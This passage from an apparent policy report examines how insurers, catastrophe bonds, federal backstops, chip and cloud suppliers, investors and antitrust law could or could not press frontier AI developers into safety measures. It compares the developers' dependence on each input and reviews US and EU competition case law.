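The plan could begin without new laws, although its proponents want governments to require reports of severe incidents. For the largest risks, such as biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over AI, they propose special arrangements, which could include a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee. They warn that an accident with about $100 billion in direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers then withdrew cover.

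The 2030 target is partly a sales pitch, since many of the authors work for insurers, brokers and AIUC. CSIS is less optimistic about the pace, noting that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors take on a risk that insurers find too large. Such bonds usually cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose a version for frontier developers. For a $100 million bond, it would work as follows:

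1. Investors pay $100 million into a separate company that holds the money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a fee, or coupon, of $10 million to $14 million a year.
3. If no covered disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors get their $100 million back.
4. If one does, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors lose that amount.

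Reti and Weil base the coupon on a guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the true risk is so uncertain, investors would want an extra four to six times that amount, or 8% to 12%, which brings the coupon to between 10% and 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

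An independent index would score each developer's safety, and developers with worse scores would pay more on their bonds. If the best developer paid 10% and the worst 14% on a $100 million bond, the worst would save $4 million a year by matching the best, far too little to pay for the $0.3 billion precaution in the earlier example. The disclosure investors would demand may matter more than the price. To sell the bonds, developers would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits, and other suppliers and funders could then use this information.

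It is difficult to define the event that triggers payment. Reti and Weil compare three methods.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Ties payment to actual legal responsibility | May take years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to a set amount of resources | Pays quickly | May not match the harm |
| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set level | Avoids deciding which developer was at fault | Makes careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

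One proposal combines methods, for example by setting money aside after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. In published comments, readers asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, or if several developers' systems worked together. One reader objected that no courts or industry would be left after the worst catastrophes.

Hurricane bonds suit investors who want to spread their risks, because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market as a whole. An AI disaster, however, would probably also cause technology shares to fall. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but the expense would raise the return they want from an AI bond. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and so has an interest in the proposal.

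### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered government guarantee, similar to the nuclear scheme, for correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb, and introduce it in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, which CSIS considers the cheapest step and the one its other recommendations depend on. It would also license independent organisations to verify companies' safety practices, so that insurers know more about the risks they cover.

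The nuclear scheme raises roughly $16 billion, mostly from reactor owners after an accident. If five AI developers had to supply the same amount, each would owe about $3.2 billion. Anthropic could probably pay this from its cash, but a smaller developer might not be able to. If private money covered the first $16 billion of a $200 billion accident and the government covered the rest, taxpayers would pay $184 billion.

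The backstop could pay for larger losses than the other designs, because a government can tax and borrow, but its effect on safety is less certain. If a developer's liability ended at $16 billion, a company as rich as Alphabet would have less reason than it has now to prevent a larger accident. Congress could reduce this problem by charging developers for the guarantee and charging less to those that reduced their risk. But CSIS is mainly concerned that uninsured businesses will adopt AI too slowly, and a guarantee designed to speed up adoption could lead companies to take more risks.

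| Design | Law it needs | Loss it could cover | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist mutual | Compulsory insurance, preferably with no-fault liability | Perhaps $20 billion | Small accidents, product faults and losses above the limit |
| Layers of private cover | None to begin, though reporting rules would help | Billions per large business by 2030 | Model failures that hit many customers, at least at first |
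| Catastrophe bonds | None if developers buy them voluntarily | $350–500 million at first | Events outside the trigger and losses above the bond |
| Federal backstop | An act of Congress | As much as Congress promises | Losses above any limit that Congress sets |

### Insurers or paid verifiers

Several American proposals rely not on insurers but on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license and that would compete to certify AI developers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Gabriel Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. He would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that judges a developer too generously risks its own capital.

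The strength of this argument depends on how much cover the insurer sells. Suppose a lenient insurer overlooks a flaw that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount. The mistake costs it an average of $0.5 million a year on $50 million of cover, and $50 million a year on $5 billion. At today's limits, an insurer might accept the smaller loss to keep a prestigious customer.

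Developers also choose and pay their insurers, and in cyber insurance, competition for customers discouraged insurers from doing thorough inspections. A single mutual insurer that all developers had to join would avoid this problem, but an insurance mandate with many competing insurers might not.

Verifiers could also have powers that insurers lack. Under a proposal by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. An insurer could only cancel or refuse cover, which would stop a release only if the law required the developer to be insured.

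The two approaches could work together, with a licensed verifier supplying the technical tests that an insurer needs but may not be able to carry out itself. If the insurer chose and paid the verifier, the developer could not directly reward a lenient report, and the verifier would be working for a company that loses money if the report is wrong.

### What legislatures have done

No American legislature appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. In *United States*, Tam describes state laws that use other methods. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies defend themselves in court but will not fully protect them from liability.

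Congress has not passed any of the main federal proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Anthropic's draft bill would rely on evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce, who would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). China has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to buy, but CSIS presents these as a way to speed up AI adoption.

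Liability laws may affect insurance as much as a direct mandate would. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance will probably not work without liability, since a developer that owes victims nothing has little to insure. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers.

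The Trump administration has sent mixed signals on AI liability. In October it embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But in November its AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

These aims conflict. David Sacks, a member of the task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety problem reported inside a company as grounds to deny its executives cover against personal lawsuits. That might make executives fix the problem, but it might also make them discourage employees from reporting it. Protection for prompt reports could reduce that risk while leaving the company liable for the harm.

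## How far developers can replace outside suppliers and money

If a supplier or investor refuses to deal with a developer, the harm depends on how soon the developer can find a substitute. This varies widely between inputs and between companies. A developer that cannot buy insurance can still release its models and pay any claims itself, but one that cannot buy chips has to make do with those it already has.

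### Who could refuse each developer

The table assumes that the main supplier of one input refuses to deal with a developer while everyone else continues to. Each cell shows who could refuse and roughly how long the developer would need to recover. DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to use, represents China.

| Developer | Chip design | Chip manufacture | Data centres | Capital | Insurance |
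|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Only Broadcom could delay it, by 1–2 years | TSMC could; 3 years or more | No one, since it owns them | Investors could slow it; revenue covers most spending now | Little effect; it can pay at once |
| OpenAI | Nvidia could; 1–3 years | TSMC could; 3 years or more | A cloud provider could; 12–18 months | Investors could; months, if others step in | Some effect, since it is losing money |
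| Anthropic | Google or Nvidia could; 1–2 years | TSMC could; 3 years or more | A cloud provider could; 12–18 months | Investors have little hold for a few years | Little effect; it can pay at once |
| Meta | Nvidia could; 1–3 years | TSMC could; 3 years or more | Few could, since it owns many | Investors could slow it; it has advertising revenue now | Little effect; it can pay at once |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Nvidia could; 2 years or more | TSMC could; 3 years or more | No one, since it owns them | Investors could slow it; it has money from its listing | Little effect; it can pay at once |
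| DeepSeek | US law already limits Nvidia; Huawei replaces part, the rest may take years | US law already limits TSMC; 5 years or more | Western providers have little hold | Chinese money is available now | Little effect |

These times are estimates. The figure for data centres is based on Anthropic's bookings, which it usually makes 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The figures for chips reflect how long companies take to design a chip and build a factory to make it. If all of a developer's cloud providers together refused to supply it, the developer would need much longer than 18 months, because it would have to build its own data centres.

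### Custom chips

Nvidia's accelerators can do many kinds of computing. A company that designs a chip for its own models can leave out features it doesn't need and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Google has used its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon's latest chip, Trainium3, should have more than four times the computing power of the previous one, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025).

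OpenAI, which started later, announced in October 2025 that it would design accelerators with Broadcom, a chip company that also helps produce Google's TPUs. The two had already worked together for about 18 months, and they planned to install the first machines in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Even a rich developer therefore needs at least two years to get its first custom chips, and several more before they can handle most of its computing.

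These custom chips weaken Nvidia's position but not TSMC's, because TSMC makes both them and Nvidia's chips. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a designer would have to rework its chip for their factories and then wait for capacity. Custom chips also need the same high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's.

A developer without its own chip can spread its work over several designs, as Anthropic does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) totals the deals named in the company's first public filing at $782 billion to $807 billion. Just over half of that is for TPUs, which Google designs, so Anthropic has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by relying heavily on one of its main competitors.

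### Several landlords, or none

A developer that rents from several cloud providers loses only part of its computing if one of them refuses to supply it, and it may no longer owe that provider money. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses their computing, but according to Tom's Hardware, it can leave if the provider seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. A provider that cut Anthropic off without a contractual right to do so might therefore release it from those payments. Google would be risking about $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

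Finding new capacity is harder. Anthropic's short-term leases from SpaceX suggest that a developer can sometimes replace a lot of capacity quickly if it pays enough. But SpaceX had a spare data centre, and a developer that compute providers refused at another time might not find one.

OpenAI's accounts also suggest that replacement is slow. OpenAI signed very large contracts with Oracle and Amazon in 2025, but Microsoft still received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and almost half of its total costs that year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI has not published these accounts, but a journalist obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. The payments probably include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as computing, so they somewhat overstate OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

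Google, Meta and SpaceX avoid the problem by owning data centres, but they still need chips and enough electricity. In June 2026 American energy regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, IBTimes UK reports. Companies can generate their own power instead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had made a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, but notes that Reuters could not verify it.

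### Anthropic's cash and what it has promised to pay

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the filing as quoted by thezvi. The total was $131.7 billion, and it was almost the same on 30 September, at $131.8 billion. Press reports often say that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, which is right if the figure includes investments it could quickly sell. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger reserves at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

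The November share sale added to Anthropic's reserves. The company had expected to raise about $84.6 billion after fees, based on the middle of its original price range, and it then sold more shares at a higher price. Even the earlier estimate would bring its reserves to about $216 billion, before subtracting any spending since September.

Anthropic's commitments are about four times as large. They had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, Observer reports. Anthropic can manage that first portion, because its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity.

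If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $68 billion, it would have a shortfall of $35 billion a year before paying staff or other costs. Its reserves could cover this for a few years, so investors would have little effect by refusing it money today. They could regain leverage towards the end of the decade if sales disappoint.

### Other sources of money

Google and Meta can pay for most of what they build from advertising and other sales, but even Google now needs outside money to build at its current pace. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its business generated, which left a gap of $9.1 billion (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Its parent company, Alphabet, sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares in the same quarter (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*,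 2026).

If nobody had bought them, Google could have closed the gap by cutting its building programme by about 18% or by drawing on its own reserves. Investors could slow Google slightly but could not stop it. Their influence may grow, because the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027. It also has large commitments, which *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts at $1.08 trillion.

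SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). It also receives billions of dollars a quarter in rent from Anthropic, another frontier developer, and this money helps pay for SpaceX's own models.

Developers that need more than this can turn to sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf despite his misgivings, because staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. A developer willing to take money from investors it has doubts about can also take it from those who don't ask about safety.

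Lenders are another source of money, but suppliers often have to share the risk. In October 2026 four financial companies agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for lease to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom covers any shortfall below 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes. For example, if Anthropic owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion. Forkast reports that in similar deals, the safest part of the debt carries Broadcom's credit rating rather than Anthropic's.

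Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, to cover lease payments. This lets Anthropic rely less on ordinary investors, but only by relying more on a chip supplier. Broadcom would have a lot to lose by cutting Anthropic off. The TPUs would probably sell for a low price, because far fewer customers can use them than can use Nvidia's chips.

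### Self-insurance

A company self-insures when it pays for its own losses instead of buying insurance. Large developers already do this in part, as Anthropic did with its copyright settlement.

Trout thinks $20 billion is the most insurance cover any company could buy. Anthropic's reserves are about ten times that, so it could pay for a $20 billion accident even if every insurer refused to cover the company. Self-insurance also gives it a reason to be careful, since it would bear the whole loss. But it has promised most of its reserves to suppliers, and after a $200 billion accident, victims would have to compete with those suppliers for what was left.

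OpenAI is less able to do this because it is losing billions of dollars a quarter and may need investors' approval to spend their money on claims.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell computing to Anthropic and compete with it. Most suppliers of computing on this scale have a financial interest in how well their customers' models sell.

A cloud provider that also sells its own AI models could gain financially from refusing to serve a rival developer. If the refusal lost the provider $3 billion in profit but customers leaving the rival brought it $4 billion in profit, it would come out $1 billion ahead.

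Such a provider can credibly threaten to refuse developers, but it would profit from refusing careful developers as well as careless ones. The threat therefore makes developers more careful only if they expect care to protect them from refusal.

A provider that owns shares in its customer has less reason to refuse service. If the refusal also reduced the value of its stake by $5 billion, the provider would lose $4 billion overall and might tolerate careless work. Google, with its large stake in Anthropic, may well be in this position. A fall in the value of its SpaceX stake also hurt its third-quarter profit, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

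A supplier that also develops AI cannot enforce a standard by refusing to supply itself. If Google required outside audits of its TPU customers but exempted Gemini, it would raise its rivals' costs and leave one of the most capable developers unchecked. Its customers could reasonably insist that the same evaluator examine Google's models under the same rules.

### Chinese substitutes

American export controls have already forced Chinese developers to look for substitutes. Huawei designs accelerators, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, so its advanced chips take longer and cost more to produce. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. In January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu,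 said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei's chips. That is progress, but image models usually need much less computing than frontier language models, so it does not show that Huawei's chips can fully replace Nvidia's.

Money is easier to replace. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. The Chinese state set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) chip fund in 2024 and a separate 60 billion yuan AI fund in 2025. Western investors and insurers have almost no leverage over a company with such backers.

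Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can run these models or train them further. A supplier that later stopped serving the developer could not recall the published copies. A Western company that failed a safety audit could build on a published model, which takes far less computing than training its own from scratch.

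A condition that only Western firms imposed would therefore apply mainly to Western developers. Its effect on their lead over Chinese developers would depend on whether it delayed them once or slowed their progress continuously. If they were nine months ahead, a one-time delay of three months would reduce the lead to six months. If the condition instead slowed their progress by a quarter, they would make nine months' progress each year while Chinese developers made twelve, and the lead would disappear after three years.

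Chinese developers learn from Western ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training models on Claude's answers. If copying matters a lot, slower progress in the West would slow Chinese developers too. Shortages of advanced chips also hold them back. A safety condition limited to testing and security might reduce Western developers' lead only slightly, and better security could protect that lead by making models harder to steal. A long pause would be much riskier unless China accepted something similar. The Chinese government could impose the same condition through Huawei, SMIC and the state funds.

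### Which chokepoints will last

Insurers cannot force a frontier developer to do anything today, and they will have even less influence as developers build up cash, unless a law requires developers to carry insurance. Investors still have considerable leverage over OpenAI, probably until it lists its shares in the first half of 2027. They will have little leverage over Anthropic until its computing bills rise towards the end of the decade.

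Each cloud provider should have less leverage over Anthropic in 2027 and 2028, as the company receives capacity it has ordered from other suppliers. Nvidia's leverage over developers will probably weaken between 2027 and 2029 as they install more TPUs, Trainium chips and chips designed by OpenAI. Nvidia will still have strong leverage over SpaceX, which uses no comparable alternative.

Developers will probably depend on TSMC, ASML and the memory makers until at least 2030. New factories take years to build and need ASML's machines, and every custom chip adds to demand for the same production lines. China may reduce its dependence on foreign factories sooner than Western developers do, because it has no choice, but its chips will probably remain worse for several years.

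Third parties that deal directly with developers are therefore losing leverage first. If Nvidia or a cloud provider wanted to impose a safety condition, its best chance would be in contracts it signs over the next year or two. After that, an enforcer may have to work through TSMC, which would find it much harder to single out one careless developer.

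## Antitrust law and political pressure on joint conditions

A developer can escape one cloud provider's safety condition by moving to another provider. Providers could address this by agreeing to impose the same condition, but competition law is much stricter about such agreements than about a sales policy that one company sets on its own.

### Acting alone and acting together

An American company can normally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). A cloud provider that decided on its own to serve only audited developers could rely on that rule. The main exception is that companies with monopoly power may not exclude rivals to gain or protect a monopoly. Nvidia might break the law if it refused to sell chips to a developer designing a competing chip and called the refusal a safety measure.

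Courts apply two main standards to agreements under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

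Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) writes that this ruling arguably stops the authorities from balancing harm to competition against other goals. Suppliers would therefore do better to argue that audits help customers compare developers, which improves competition on quality.

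### Boycotts and private standards

In the 1930s American makers of original dresses agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies. Their Fashion Originators' Guild audited members' books, fined members that broke the rules and ran its own trial and appeal tribunals. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been illegal even if the copying was also against the law. The Court described the guild as an "extra-governmental agency".

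*Radiant Burners* (1961) is closer to AI safety. A gas-industry association tested burners, and utilities refused to supply gas for any burner without the association's seal of approval. A manufacturer denied the seal claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer's case go ahead as a per se claim.

The Court later narrowed the per se rule. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops, had expelled a member without a hearing. In 1985 the Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A joint refusal by compute suppliers might well still be automatically illegal, since frontier developers cannot train models without them.

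*Allied Tube* (1988) shows how competitors can misuse a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing around wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and it lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the largest steel-tubing maker was not immune from antitrust liability. It accepted that private standards can benefit consumers, provided the procedure for setting them keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. An AI audit standard that Google and Microsoft controlled would invite the same complaint from smaller developers.

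### Three cloud providers and one refusal

Suppose three cloud providers control 70% of the rentable capacity for large training runs, and a developer refuses an outside audit.

If one provider turns the developer away on its own, it probably does not break antitrust law, because it has no monopoly and the developer can try the other two. The others may copy the policy after reading about it. Parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement, but emails in which the three promised each other to keep to the policy probably would.

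If the three agree to refuse the developer, it will argue that they have cut it off from something essential, as happened to the burner manufacturer. The providers can reply that courts mostly reserve the per se rule for boycotts that hurt the boycotters' competitors. That is a good answer for a company that only rents out computing, but a poor one for Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which compete with the developer by selling their own AI models.

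If the developer proved that the refusal cost it $2 billion, American law would triple the damages to $6 billion, and the developer could collect all of it from any one of the three providers. Even with a 10% chance of losing, they would face an expected cost of $600 million plus legal fees.

| How the providers arrive at the same condition | What a court would ask | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
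| Each decides alone | Did they secretly agree? | Low, unless one has monopoly power |
| An independent body writes a standard and each provider decides whether to use it | Did competitors bias the standard? | Moderate |
| They agree to refuse unaudited developers | Is the refusal illegal per se, or does it do more harm than good? | High |
| A statute requires them to refuse | Did they go further than the statute? | Very low |

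Felstead reaches similar conclusions about developers that pause their own work. A truly voluntary pause raises little concern, an agreement to pause carries considerable risk, and a pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law.

Working through a supplier can still carry antitrust risk. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded the main toymakers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. Each toymaker agreed on the understanding that its competitors would too, and a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toymakers had in effect agreed with each other. Developers that told Nvidia they would accept a limit on training only if their rivals did could be in the same position. A supplier is safer if it sets the condition for its own reasons and doesn't pass promises between developers.

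Insurers have more freedom because a 1945 law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, exempts much of their business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. The exemption does not cover boycotts, but in *Hartford Fire* (1993) the Supreme Court distinguished boycotts from agreements on the terms of the cover itself. American insurers might therefore be able to agree that any policy for a frontier developer must require an audit, but they could not agree to refuse a developer unrelated cover, such as fire insurance, until it accepted the audit.

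### European Union law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that bring economic benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place. Companies have to prove that their agreement meets these conditions.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines apply this test to sustainability standards. They offer some protection to standards that are open and transparent, but not to those that force outsiders to comply, even indirectly. A joint refusal to serve unaudited developers would force them to comply, so the three providers would need to satisfy the general exception instead.

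A dominant supplier acting alone also faces antitrust risk in Europe. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the European Commission recently adopted comprehensive guidance on when it is illegal for dominant companies to exclude others. According to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust enforcer has also said that competition reduces the risks of AI, so the enforcer probably has little sympathy for a joint slowdown.

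### The net-zero alliances

Insurers and banks have already tried joint conditions on climate change. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, founded in 2021, promised to cut the emissions linked to their policies to net zero by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks". In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and members including AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left within weeks. The alliance dropped its requirement to set targets that summer and disbanded in 2024.

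The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted longer. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, and Canadian, Japanese and British banks followed. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to end it as a membership organisation.

No court had ruled against either alliance. Munich Re's departure is the best evidence that legal risk mattered apart from political pressure, because it left before the attorneys general wrote and a German insurer has less to fear from American state politics. But Republicans in Congress were already threatening climate alliances with antitrust investigations when it left.

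Politics explains the timing of the banks' departures better than antitrust law does. The law did not change that winter, but Donald Trump had just won the presidential election. Texas also had a law denying public contracts to companies that boycott the energy industry, and its attorney general dropped reviews of several banks after they left the alliance. The American banks that left the Equator Principles in 2024 had faced similar criticism.

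The effects of antitrust law and political pressure can't be completely separated. State attorneys general are elected politicians who can bring antitrust suits, and a company may leave an alliance to avoid the cost of a suit it expects to win. Clearer antitrust rules would help with only part of the problem, because suppliers that jointly imposed a safety condition could follow the law and still lose government contracts.

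### The suit against the asset managers

In November 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest American asset managers. The states claim that the managers used their combined shareholdings in competing coal companies to cut coal output, raising energy prices. They also treat the managers' membership of climate coalitions as collusion, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026).

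A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit*, 2025). The decision means the states' theory is legally possible, but it did not settle whether the managers did what the states allege. The two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), filed a statement supporting the suit.

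Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied wrongdoing. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) lists what it promised not to do:

- use its shares to direct a company's business strategy;
- threaten to sell its shares to influence a company;
- nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals.

BlackRock and State Street have narrowed the case against them, but in November 2026 the judge kept claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of their electricity consumers, according to *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026). Political pressure can evidently ease while a lawsuit continues, as BlackRock's political position in Texas has improved. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) credits the company's investments in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

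The suit shows a direct legal risk for diversified investors in AI. If several funds with shares in the same developers pressed those developers to delay their models, a state could describe this as rival managers using common shareholdings to reduce output. Vanguard has given up nearly all the means it would need to apply such pressure.

### When officials apply the pressure

Instead of passing a law, a government might quietly ask a bank, insurer or cloud provider to drop a developer. The Supreme Court limited this method in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped serving gun groups. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing views the officials dislike, and that the NRA's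 claim could proceed. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Vullo* protects speech, so it would not stop a regulator from enforcing a safety law against a developer's suppliers. Officials can still try to persuade companies, too. But a developer that had criticised the government could claim that safety was a pretext for punishing its criticism, and this claim would be more believable if officials had applied the pressure in private and the safety standard was not written down.

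Since 2025 the federal government has also made it riskier for banks to refuse customers. In August 2025 Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that had turned people away for their political or religious beliefs, or for lawful business the bank disliked on political grounds. Banking regulators stopped having examiners assess harm to a bank's reputation as a separate risk.

The order does not apply to chipmakers or cloud providers. It makes a safety condition harder for a bank to defend, because a developer that skips a voluntary audit has usually broken no law. A bank could still refuse to lend on the grounds that an accident might leave the developer unable to repay, as long as the bank had evidence and treated similar borrowers alike.

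### Making room for safety cooperation

Felstead doubts that most joint safety work by developers, such as testing each other's models, is illegal. He thinks uncertainty is enough to discourage it, however, and puts forward four remedies:

1. Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act puts joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict supply, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses.
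2. Congress could exempt information sharing about risks from frontier models, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
3. The federal antitrust authorities could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety.
4. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to sue over a plan.

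Felstead wrote about developers, and his proposals would help suppliers less. The exclusion in the 1993 act would apply to the three cloud providers' joint refusal, and his exception for pauses might not protect it. The providers could ask for a review letter, but the department might decline to state its intentions. Even a favourable letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

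American officials have so far offered AI developers meetings and perhaps guidance. After Amodei asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him their concerns, and the department was reportedly considering guidance. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

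AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia have opposed exceptions for particular industries.

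On 18 September, before any guidance was issued, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that much of their evidence is public, consisting of Amodei's essay and the other leaders' replies on the same day. Public statements of support look like weak proof of a binding agreement, but if they are enough to attract a lawsuit, a signed agreement between cloud providers almost certainly would be too.

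### Who authorised the enforcers?

According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a developer slowing down by itself, but they want governments to make the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also opposes letting a few commercially aligned companies write rules under an antitrust waiver.

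The same objection applies to suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon, which nobody elected to decide which AI systems are safe. A developer they refused to supply might never learn what evidence they had used, and would have no independent body to appeal to.

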